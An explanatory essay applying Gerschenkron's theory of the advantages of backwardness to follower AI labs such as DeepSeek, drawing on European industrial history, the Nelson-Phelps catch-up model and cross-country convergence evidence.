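# Do follower labs gain advantages of backwardness in frontier AI?

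## What the question means

In September 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 in mathematics. What did DeepSeek save by coming second?

Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s that countries which industrialize late can grow faster than the pioneers, because they borrow what the pioneers had to invent. Economists call this gain the advantage of backwardness. Similarly, a few AI companies now lead and many follow, and the followers can read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and pay to use their models. It is much less clear whether any of this helps the followers catch up or only keeps them from falling further behind.

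Even the R1 case is hard to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on doctoral-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). The final stage of training cost $294,000. That figure excludes trial runs on a smaller model and the base model underneath R1, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train and offers a speculative guess of ten times that for o1.

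Some of the tenfold difference may come from knowing that o1 worked, but some of R1's savings had nothing to do with o1. Epoch AI points out in a study of R1's training that DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which makes the model cheaper to run, dates from a June 2024 paper. OpenAI did not release o1 until September. Separating the two kinds of savings requires some knowledge of how these models are made.

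### How a lab makes a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and making one means finding good values for them. Researchers start with experiments, training smaller models to learn which designs, data and settings to use in a large training run. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that AI labs pay for goes into experiments. DeepSeek tried R1's method on a model with 30 billion parameters before using it on one more than twenty times larger.

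The lab then pre-trains the model on an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

A model at this point continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or solve hard problems. Post-training works on that. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only a way of scoring attempts. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, Guo and colleagues had the model write 16 attempts at each problem, checked the final answers automatically, and gave attempt *i* an "advantage" of

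*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the successful chains of reasoning more likely and the failed ones less so. Over the 10,400 steps of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

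Release comes last. A lab can sell access through a paid interface (an API), where customers send text and get text back but never hold the weights, or it can publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and train further. The choice affects what a follower can obtain. When OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, but it kept the raw chains of reasoning hidden, partly for competitive advantage. Rivals therefore learned that a model could be trained this way, and roughly by what method, but had to work out the rest themselves.

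### Who leads and who follows

A frontier lab, or leader, is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A follower lab also builds general-purpose models but reaches a given capability after the leaders do. In late November 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nearly all other developers are followers, and some have far more computing power than others.

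Meta and xAI have plenty of compute. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that on 12 October Meta launched a family of models that the company says can compete at the frontier. If so, Meta may not be a follower much longer. xAI is harder to reconcile with the view that compute alone determines a lab's position. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is seven or eight times its equally speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 150 to Grok 4's 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, though the margins of error overlap.

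Most Chinese labs have much less compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146 on the ECI with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because its model came out five months after Grok 4 and could draw on more of other people's work, and because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

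Mistral in France and open-model developers such as Reflection in the United States also have much less compute than the leaders, so nationality is only a rough guide to who is following whom. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure, but they have led among open-weight models. Without the models that Meta and Reflection released in October 2026, more than twenty Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

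### Four claims under one name

An advantage of backwardness is a gain in speed or cost that a latecomer has because others are ahead, and that is larger the further behind the latecomer starts. A lab that trains cheaply because its engineers are clever doesn't have this kind of advantage, since it would train just as cheaply with nobody ahead. A cost saving that is the same for every follower, whether three months or three years behind, doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't grow with the size of the gap.

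Someone who says that followers have it easier could mean any of four things:

- following is cheaper;
- followers improve faster the further behind they are;
- followers earn more;
- followers overtake.

People switch between these, but one can easily be true without another. Suppose a leader scores 100 on a capability scale and gains 15 points a year, while one follower scores 84 and another scores 60.

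| | Points behind at the start | Year's gain if distance makes no difference | Points behind after | Year's gain if distance helps | Points behind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (100) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Near follower (84) | 16 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 12 |
| Far follower (60) | 40 | 15 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

If distance from the leader makes no difference to yearly gains, both followers might still pay only a fifth of what the leader paid to reach each score, but neither would get any closer to the leader. If distance helps, each follower gains the leader's 15 points a year plus a quarter of its own gap. The far follower then gains the most, which is an advantage of backwardness in the full sense, but it never catches up. A 40-point gap that shrinks by a quarter every year is still about 2 points after ten years.

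A follower can overtake the leader without any advantage of backwardness. If the near follower bought enough chips to gain 40 points in a year, it would finish at 124 to the leader's 115, and it might have gained those 40 points even with nobody to copy. This matters for judging Meta and xAI, because a rich follower that reaches the front may have got there simply by buying enough chips.

Earnings are another separate question. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion to reach 100 and takes in $3 billion from customers who want the best model available. A follower reaches 100 a year later for $200 million, but it competes with four rivals selling much the same thing and takes in only $150 million. It loses $50 million despite spending a fifth as much as the leader. With different prices, the follower could be the one to profit, even if it stayed 15 points behind indefinitely.

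R1 is at best evidence for the first claim. It matched o1 in mathematics, but OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

### Who gains more

A benefit narrows the gap in capability only if it is asymmetric, which means that it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI puts the point in terms of compute: if the same trick helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Say the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower 10. A trick that makes training twice as efficient gives them the equivalent of 200 and 20, and nothing has changed between them. If only the follower can use the trick, the figures are 100 and 20, and the gap has halved to fivefold. In general,

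new gap = old gap × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

so a follower needs an efficiency gain ten times the leader's to wipe out a tenfold gap.

Only the follower gains at the moment of copying, but the leader made the same proportional gain when it invented the trick. That invention turned 100 against 10 into 200 against 10, widening the gap from tenfold to twentyfold. When the follower copies the trick, the gap returns to tenfold, which is the older difference in compute. The follower also avoids the experiments that led to the trick, though this apparently removes only part of its experimental work. In Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

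Some benefits even favor the leader. Google published the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and anyone may use it, but its efficiency gains are larger for labs that train with more compute.

The same test applies to low prices, which people often credit to followers. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $0.94 per task against $2.75. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Fable 5 at $1.04, so a leader could also offer near-frontier answers at a low price.

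### Firms and months

The comparison with industrializing countries is imperfect in two ways. The first is that labs are firms. A country that falls behind still has its workers and its home market a generation later, but a firm can run out of money, lose its best researchers to a rival or change its strategy. Meta's chief executive, for example, argued for open models in 2024, the company then backed away from them, and in October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

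A country can also gain on the leaders through many firms at once. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders on every measure, but that different companies may pass them in particular fields, as ByteDance has in AI video. China could then catch up, in a sense, without any Chinese lab having done so. Evidence about countries can therefore support a different conclusion from evidence about labs, and a good deal of commentary doesn't distinguish between the two.

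Speed also strains the analogy, because industrial latecomers had decades in which to borrow and an AI lab has months. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. A follower that completely understood a leader's new model on the day it came out would still have to train its own, and if that took three months, the frontier would have risen another three or four points. The real delay is probably longer than release dates suggest, since OpenAI had most likely finished o1 some time before announcing it.

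## How late industrializers caught up

By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, where the industrial revolution had begun. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) that Germany rose because its firms took over methods of machine production that British manufacturers had worked out over more than a century, with many false starts. Britain's bans on artisans emigrating and on exporting machinery, which Parliament had lifted by 1843, did not prevent this transfer.

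Veblen thought Germany also gained because it could adopt British machines without the working habits, property arrangements and older equipment that had developed alongside them. Britain, meanwhile, was at a disadvantage from having industrialized first. Veblen's famous example was its "silly little bobtailed" coal wagons. He argued that larger wagons would have carried coal more cheaply, but the sidings, stations and loading gear were all built for small ones and would have had to be changed too.

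An industrial leader can fall behind in equipment even if its managers make no mistakes. Suppose an old plant costs £8 a ton to run and a modern one £6, and that building either adds £3 a ton. A British firm that already owns the old plant compares £8 with £9 and keeps it. A German firm that owns nothing compares £11 with £9 and builds the modern plant. The German firm now has more advanced equipment, but the British firm still produces for £1 a ton less. A latecomer can therefore look more modern than the leader without being able to undersell it. The gap in equipment closes when the old plant wears out, unless everything has to change at once, as with the wagons.

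Historians disagree about the efficiency of Britain's small coal wagons. Van Vleck (1995), in *Reassessing Technological Backwardness*, defended them as part of a larger distribution system, in which small loads gave flexibility and reduced the use of more expensive delivery methods. A reply, *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999), disputed that defense.

### Gerschenkron's propositions

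Gerschenkron turned the idea into a general account of European industrialization. In his 1952 essay, which opens *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he began from Marx's remark that an advanced country shows a backward one its own future. He called this a half-truth, and argued that backward countries had often industrialized at a different speed and in a different way because they were backward.

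In 1962 Gerschenkron reduced the argument to six propositions, which Lin (2016) reproduces in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*. They describe features of industrialization that are more pronounced the more backward a country is when it starts to industrialize.

1. Manufacturing grows suddenly and fast, in a "great spurt." A country further behind has more proven technology waiting for it. It also can't easily adopt that technology piece by piece, since an ironworks needs a railway to bring its coal and a railway needs an ironworks to make its rails. Growth is held up for a long time and then begins in many industries together.
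2. Plants and firms are large. The efficient size of a blast furnace or a steelworks rose during the nineteenth century, so countries that bought later bought bigger. A few big plants also need fewer experienced managers than many small ones.
3. Industry leans toward producers' goods, such as steel and machinery, and away from consumers' goods such as cloth. Technology was advancing quickly in heavy industry by the late nineteenth century, so latecomers had most to borrow there.
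4. Households have to consume less. If it takes £3 of new capital to produce an extra £1 a year, an economy growing at 3% must invest 9% of its income, and one growing at 8% must invest 24%. Unless foreigners lend the difference, it comes out of consumption.
5. Special institutions gather capital and direct its use, with more compulsion the more backward the country. Savings are small and scattered, people distrust industry, the plants are expensive and entrepreneurs are scarce.
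6. Agriculture does little to help. Where farm workers' productivity is not rising, they cannot buy much from the new factories, and heavy taxes on them shrink that market further.

Gerschenkron also argued in 1952 that the further behind a country was, the more sacrifice industrialization demanded, and the stronger the belief people needed to accept it. To overcome routine and prejudice in a backward country, he wrote, "a stronger medicine is needed than the promise of a better allocation of resources" (quoted in Alston and Mueller 2016, *Economic Backwardness and Catching Up*). His examples were the Saint-Simonian socialism of French bankers, German nationalism and, in the Russia of the 1890s, Marxism.

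Only the great spurt is fully an advantage of backwardness. Lower consumption is a drawback of the spurt. The banks and ministries that raise capital compensate for a weakness the leader never had, so they may remove a handicap without giving the latecomer an advantage.

### Britain, Germany and Russia

Gerschenkron sorted countries into three tiers by who organized the first burst of investment. In Britain, factory owners did it themselves. Early textile machinery was cheap enough for a family or a partnership to buy, and owners expanded by reinvesting their profits. Growth was slow by later standards. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British industrial output rose about 2% a year from 1780 to 1800 and close to 3% a year from 1800 to 1830.

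When Germany began to industrialize rapidly, around 1850, competing required railways, deep mines and steelworks, which few families could pay for. The Schaaffhausen bank in Cologne, which became a joint-stock company in 1848, developed into the first universal bank, a new type that takes deposits, makes long-term loans to firms, sells their shares to the public and often places its own people on their boards. Germany also borrowed some of this banking model from abroad, as a French bank, the Crédit Mobilier, helped found the Darmstädter Bank (Munro, 2006, *German Banking and Commercial Organization*). According to the University of Toronto's *Summaries of Lectures in ECO 303Y1*, none of the great German investment banks failed and most paid 6% to 8%, which persuaded rich landowners to invest their savings in industry. Walther Hoffmann estimates that German industrial output grew a little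 under 4% a year from 1850 to 1913.

In Russia, the most backward case, the banks were too weak to finance industrialization. The tsar had freed the serfs only in 1861, few people had savings, and standards of commercial honesty were so low that, in Gerschenkron's view, no bank could have raised enough long-term money. The state provided the financing instead, above all under Sergei Witte, finance minister from 1892 to 1903. Witte's ministry built railways, including most of the Trans-Siberian, and ordered the rails and locomotives from Russian works at generous prices behind a high tariff. It paid for this with taxes on everyday goods and with foreign loans, which became easier to raise after Russia joined the gold standard in 1897. Gerschenkron put Russia's industrial growth in the 1890s at about 8% a year.

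Under Gerschenkron's scheme, banks should take over from the state as a country becomes less backward, and firms should later free themselves from the banks. He thought he saw the first of these changes in Russia between 1907 and 1914, when the St. Petersburg banks took on much of what the ministry had done. War and revolution then ended this shift.

Growth rates were higher in the more backward countries, as the theory implies, but the comparison overstates the difference. The Russian figure covers one boom decade, while the German figure covers more than sixty years. Gerschenkron estimated Russian growth at about 5.7% from 1885 to the First World War, still faster than Germany's but by much less. Russia also started from a very low base. If a country that produces 20 units grows 8% in a year, it adds 1.6 units, while a country that produces 100 and grows 3% adds 3, so the gap in units widens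 even though the poorer country is catching up in proportion.

### Testing the propositions

Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when the theory's author chose them. In *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, Barsby (1969) ran what was, as far as he knew, the first statistical test of the theory, using France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Russia. He left out England because it industrialized first and had no one to borrow from. He also calculated a measure of backwardness from income per head and the share of workers in farming. It ranked the countries in nearly the same order as the dates of their industrial spurts, so the dates could serve as a simpler measure.

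Barsby could test only three of the six propositions. According to an essay from Habs Elstree (2024), an English school, he found that more backward countries had faster manufacturing growth and put more stress on producers' goods, but that farm productivity did not follow the predicted pattern. He lacked adequate data on plant size and consumption, and he did not try to test the role of institutions.

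In a less noticed result, Barsby found that the later a country's spurt, the larger the share of producers' goods in its manufacturing when the spurt began. The rank correlation across six countries was 0.94, which means that the two orderings differ only by one swap between neighbors. Only six of the 720 possible orderings match that well or better, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Barsby concluded that later countries had been absorbing foreign technology gradually for years. A spurt that looks like rapid imitation may therefore depend on a long period of learning before it, which makes following slower and more expensive than the growth rate during the spurt suggests.

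Four years later, Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, tested the claim about banks. If Gerschenkron was right, banks should have mattered little in England, a great deal in moderately backward countries, and less in very backward ones, where the state took charge. Good measured the importance of banks by their assets as a share of national product, at the start of each country's spurt and twenty years later.

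| Country | Spurt begins | Bank assets ÷ national product at start | After 20 years | Growth of the ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1783 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.4% |
| France | 1829 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.0% |
| Belgium | 1833 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 4.8% |
| Germany | 1850 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 6.3% |
| Denmark | 1870 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.1% |
| Sweden | 1880 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.0% |
| Russia | 1884 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.3% |
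| Italy | 1896 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.5% |

The growth rates fit the theory fairly well. Banks expanded fastest in Belgium and Germany, and only France fits badly. The ratios contradict the theory, because twenty years into their spurts the three moderately backward countries had the smallest banking sectors. Good suggested that banking had spread across Europe more or less independently of industry. Countries that industrialized late already had large banks when they began, while German banks may have grown quickly because industry needed money and the capital market was weak. In that case the banks were responding to industrialization as much as causing it.

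Good allowed that Gerschenkron could still be right, because the guidance bankers gave to firms may have mattered more than the size of the banks. This is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence of what the bankers did, which data on bank assets can't provide.

The most wide-ranging of these tests is more favorable. Prados de la Escosura (2007), in *European Patterns of Development in Historical Perspective*, collected data on investment, schooling, trade, employment, births and deaths in 18 European countries between 1850 and 1990. He estimated how each normally changes as income and population rise, then tested whether countries that started late departed from those patterns. The results tend to confirm that they did. But this is evidence that latecomers develop differently, not that they develop faster.

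### Cases that do not fit

Italy's industrial spurt began in 1896, later than Russia's by Good's dates, so Gerschenkron's theory implies that the state should have led it. But Gerschenkron found that the Italian state did rather badly. Its tariffs protected wheat and cotton more than engineering, and he gave new banks on the German model much of the credit for Italy's growth. He estimated that industry grew 6.7% a year from 1896 to 1908, which was a real spurt, but weaker than he expected from so late a starter.

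Hungary's government did offer manufacturers subsidies and tax exemptions, but the country's leading industry was milling Hungarian wheat into flour. Much of the flour was sold in Austria, and Austrian investors supplied a good part of the capital. Agriculture was therefore central to Hungary's growth, whereas the sixth proposition gives it almost no role.

Bulgaria is the most damaging of the three cases because it was among the poorest countries in Europe and its government passed laws to encourage industry from the 1890s, yet it never had an industrial spurt like Russia's in that decade. Gerschenkron studied the case and blamed the state for never committing to industrialization as Witte's ministry had. He may well be right, but his explanation also means that backwardness did not reliably produce the institutions that were supposed to compensate for it.

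Even Germany is an imperfect example of bank-financed industrialization. If the German economy grew 2.5% a year between 1850 and 1870 and invested a tenth of its income, the increase in bank assets in Good's figures equals roughly 8% of total investment over those years. This understates the banks' contribution, because they also raised money for firms by selling shares to the public, and those shares did not stay on the banks' books. Still, most German investment must have come from elsewhere. Munro, in lecture notes for the University of Toronto, likewise argues that investment banks mattered in certain sectors but did not finance German industrialization as a whole.

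Albert Fishlow, a former student of Gerschenkron's, accepted much of this but defended the theory. In *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003), he described substitution as the theory's central idea. Economists had listed prerequisites for industrial growth, such as accumulated capital and a class of entrepreneurs, and Gerschenkron showed that countries without them could find substitutes. Fishlow granted that no grand scheme fits every European case, and that Gerschenkron said surprisingly little about which classes and interests controlled the interventionist state.

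The defense succeeds against the view that all countries must develop as Britain did, but it gives less support to the claim that latecomers grow faster. If German banks, Russian ministries and Hungarian flour mills can all count as substitutes, it is hard to predict what a backward country will do or to name a result that would prove the theory wrong.

### The countries that never spurted

Gerschenkron thought a backward country's opportunity to catch up depended on adequate natural resources and on the removal of major obstacles such as serfdom, and he limited his main proposition to "a number of important historical instances." Backwardness created what he called a tension between what a country was and what it could become, which most backward countries in his time had not resolved. The obstacles also tend to be worse where the opportunity is greater, because countries with more technology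 to borrow usually have fewer engineers, worse roads and weaker governments.

The tests largely leave out these failures. Good omitted Austria partly because it had no recognizable spurt. Dating backwardness by the year of the spurt also excludes countries that never had one, since they have no date.

Studying only successful countries can create the pattern that the theory predicts. Suppose a country counts as industrialized if its output rises from 20 to 100 by 1913. A country that starts in 1850 needs to grow 2.6% a year, and one that starts in 1890 needs 7.2%. If the later starter also grows at 2.6%, its output reaches only 36 by 1913, so it isn't counted as a success. A comparison of the successes will then show that late starters grew faster, even if starting late helped none of them. The European evidence is less biased than this example, because scholars picked countries by the shape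 of their growth rather than by whether they reached a set level of output. But a late country whose industry grew slowly was still unlikely to be in the sample.

The case is considerably weaker in a wider sample of countries. Barsby later tested the hypothesis outside Europe and concluded that it "cannot be extended successfully" there (quoted by Habs Elstree). Lin finds that only 28 economies, many of them in Western Europe, raised their income per head as a share of the American level by more than ten percentage points between 1950 and 2008, while more than a dozen lost as much. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the gainers. Many other governments tried much of what Gerschenkron described, with state-directed capital, large plants and heavy industry. The investment typically brought a burst of growth, followed by long stagnation and frequent crises.

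The record of catching up is better for manufacturing alone. Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson (2012), in *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, find that less industrialized countries tended to have faster manufacturing growth, and that this tendency was strongest between 1950 and 1973. A country can evidently catch up in manufacturing without catching up in overall income.

The same selection bias can affect conclusions about follower labs in AI. DeepSeek became famous because R1 was good, but a company that borrowed just as freely, trained a mediocre model and gave up doesn't get the same attention.

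### Mechanisms that survive

Gerschenkron's sequence of factories, banks and states is simpler than the evidence supports, but it contains four mechanisms that we can look for separately among AI labs.

- Imitation. A latecomer avoids the leader's failed experiments, and the further behind it is, the more finished work there is to copy. This comes closest to a true advantage of backwardness, though Barsby's results suggest that copying well takes years of preparation.
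- Skipped stages. A latecomer can begin with the newest methods and never pay for the old ones. Veblen's added point, that the leader is stuck with its old equipment, probably matters less in AI, where labs replace their models far more often than Britain replaced its railways.
- Imported machinery. Buying a machine gives a follower the use of knowledge that it could not yet reproduce. It works only as long as somebody is willing to sell, and the leader can usually buy the same machine. For AI labs the machines are mainly chips.
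- Organized capital. Banks, rich parent companies or governments can pay for projects that are too large for a follower's own income. This lets a follower compete at all, but it gives no advantage over a leader that can raise just as much.

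## When being behind speeds growth

Economists' standard equation for growth by imitation comes from a paper about education, Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Better-educated American farmers adopted productive innovations earlier than other farmers, and Nelson and Phelps proposed that education pays partly because it speeds the spread of new technology. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) describes the resulting model as a formal version of Gerschenkron's hypothesis about latecomers.

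### The Nelson-Phelps model

Let *T* be the leader's level of technology and *A* the follower's. The leader's level grows at a constant rate *g*, whatever the follower does:

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀*e*^(*gt*)

The follower does no research of its own. It copies, closing a fraction *c* of the gap each year:

d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*T* − *A*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the follower's growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *c*(*T*/*A* − 1)

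This is the advantage of backwardness in one line. If *c* is 1, a follower at 80% of the leader's level grows at 25% a year, one at half the leader's level grows at 100%, and one at a quarter grows at 300%. (These are continuous rates, so growing at 100% for a year multiplies the level by about 2.7.)

The advantage shrinks as the follower uses it. Let *a* = *A*/*T* be the follower's level as a share of the leader's. Copying raises this share by *c*(1 − *a*) a year, while the leader's growth lowers it by *ga*, so

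d*a*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *a*) − *ga* = *c* − (*c* + *g*)*a*

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

*a* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *g*)

A follower below that share gains on the leader, and one above it falls further behind. With *c* = 1 and *g* = 1, the resting point is one half. A follower that starts at 10% of the leader's level reaches 35% after six months and 45% after a year, and then gains little more. A pure imitator that started at 90% would fall toward 50%.

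The time lag follows from the same result. The leader's level *L* years ago was *Te*^(−*gL*). Setting this equal to the follower's present level, *Tc*/(*c* + *g*), and solving for *L* gives

*L* = ln(1 + *g*/*c*) ÷ *g*

With *c* = 1 and *g* = 1 the lag is ln 2, or 0.69 years, which is 8.3 months.

| Copying rate *c* | Frontier growth *g* | Follower's share of the leader's level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
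| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 9.7 months |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 8.3 months |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.2 months |

A pure imitator catches up completely only if the leader stops growing. If the leader grows at any positive rate *g*, the follower eventually grows at the same rate but remains at a lower level.

### Months behind and points behind

Steady imitation should therefore produce a constant time lag. The follower in the example grows only by copying, yet it stays 8.3 months behind forever. So if Chinese labs have trailed American ones by roughly the same number of months for years, they may still be benefiting from the leaders' work. But the constant lag doesn't prove that they are, because a follower that did all its own research at the leader's pace would also stay a fixed number of months behind.

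A change in the leader's speed is more informative. Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model, in which the follower always adopts a technique after the same delay, however many it has yet to adopt. Suppose that delay is 8.3 months. If *g* doubles from 1 to 2, the follower drops from a half to a quarter of the leader's level. In the gap-closing model it drops only to a third, and its lag shortens to 6.6 months, because a wider gap gives it more to copy. If the lag shortens when the leader speeds up, that is some evidence that the gap itself speeds the follower's growth, although followers might also have bought more chips in the meantime.

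In both models, the acceleration leaves the follower further behind in level. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France. When the riders reach a descent, a thirty-second gap becomes a longer stretch of road even if everyone pedals equally hard. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now, even though the technology of the industrial revolution eventually reached Mali.

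In a study the post cites, Comin and Mestieri looked at 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The internet, for example, reached them about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology once it arrives has widened.

The same divergence can appear on a capability scale such as the ECI, where the gap in points is roughly the lag multiplied by the frontier's speed. A lag of 8.3 months behind a frontier that rises 14 points a year is a gap of about 10 points. If the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year and the lag falls to 6.6 months, the gap grows to about 15 points, so followers are catching up in months but falling behind in points.

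### What sets the copying rate

In the original model, *c* depends on education. Nelson and Phelps reasoned that an educated farmer can tell promising ideas from unpromising ones and so makes fewer mistakes when adopting early. A farmer who learns less from the technical journals is wise to wait until a neighbor has tried the new method.

In 1986 the economic historian Moses Abramovitz broadened this into what he called social capability, which covers a country's technical education and the political, commercial and financial institutions it needs to run modern industry. Abramovitz argued that countries have the most potential to catch up when they are behind in technology but advanced in social capability. On this view, South Korea in 1960 was a better candidate for catching up than an equally poor country with few schools and no working banks. His argument corrects a weakness in Gerschenkron's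 account, which treats a country's ability to use borrowed technology as secondary.

For firms, the usual term is absorptive capacity, which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in a pair of papers around 1990. They meant a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and firms build it largely by doing their own research. Research and development therefore produces new inventions and also makes a firm better at copying other people's.

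If Cohen and Levinthal are right, borrowing saves a lab less than it appears to. To judge which claims in a rival's paper matter, a lab needs engineers who have trained large models, and it needs compute to check those claims. DeepSeek's spending on its own research long before R1 was probably part of the cost of responding to o1 in four months, though accounts would not record it that way.

In the table, doubling the copying rate *c* at a given frontier speed lifts the follower from half the leader's level to two-thirds, after which it again grows only as fast as the leader. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Technology and Economic Development*, using a fuller model in which firms must spend money to adopt technology and absorptive capacity determines how much they get for it. In their model, countries with weak schools or insecure property end up poorer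 than others but grow no more slowly, because falling further behind makes adoption easier until their growth recovers.

That last step is open to doubt. It requires the benefit of backwardness to keep rising without limit, so that a country at a hundredth of the leader's level finds adoption easier than one at a tenth. Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with an alternative in which distance also makes technology harder to use. In place of *c*(*T*/*A* − 1), copying adds

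*c*(1 − *A*/*T*)

to the follower's growth rate. The difference looks minor, but this term can never exceed *c*. With *c* = 1, copying alone can't make the follower grow faster than 100% a year, however far behind it is. If the frontier grows at 50%, the follower settles at half the leader's level. If the frontier grows at 200%, the follower falls behind without end, whereas in the original model it would hold on to a third.

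Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the version with a limit fitted better. They calculated that adults in a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow as fast as America's. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. The count is less impressive than it sounds, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same countries over the same years. By 1995 the threshold was slightly higher, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it, so most of the world had enough schooling to keep up.

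Such a limit would matter more in AI than it has for countries, because the frontier can speed up sharply within a year or two. A lab that could keep pace with a slow leader might fall further and further behind a fast one, even if it copied just as well as before.

The leader's growth may also depend on the size of its lead, which all of these models rule out. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, models two rival economic blocs after the arrival of AI that can do any human job. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that makes the AI better. When hardware is plentiful, this loop can overpower diffusion if

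effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate at which the quality gap fades × rate at which the usage gap fades

Suppose both gaps would fade at 14% a year if left alone, which halves them in about five years. The right-hand side is then about 0.02. If each effect on the left is 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each is 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the leader pulls away, even though its knowledge keeps spreading to the follower. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and got both outcomes. Diffusion may therefore be too weak for the follower to catch up, but the simulations don't establish how likely that is.

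### The record across countries

Backwardness does not reliably speed up growth, since poor countries have fallen further behind rich ones over the long run. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated in 1997 that the ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest countries had grown about fivefold since 1870.

*Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025) summarizes early statistical work, which found either divergence of this kind or what economists call conditional convergence, in which a country approaches its own long-run path. That path depends on things like the country's saving, schooling and institutions. Robert Barro has called the typical speed, about 2% of the remaining distance a year, an "iron law." At that speed a country covers half the distance in 35 years.

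Conditional convergence can leave a follower permanently behind the leader. Suppose a country has a fifth of American income and its own long-run path is two-fifths of American income. If it closes 2% of the remaining gap to that path each year, measured in log income, it reaches about 28% of American income after 35 years and never exceeds 40%. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the follower also converges to a fixed share of the leader's level.

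Dani Rodrik found that labor productivity in the manufacturing industries of 118 countries converged unconditionally, at about 2.9% a year. Industries that started further from the frontier grew faster even without adjustment for their countries' schools or institutions, and at that rate they would close half the gap in 24 years. Whole economies didn't converge in the same way because too few people in poor countries work in those industries. Bénétrix and colleagues found a similar pattern in manufacturing over a longer period.

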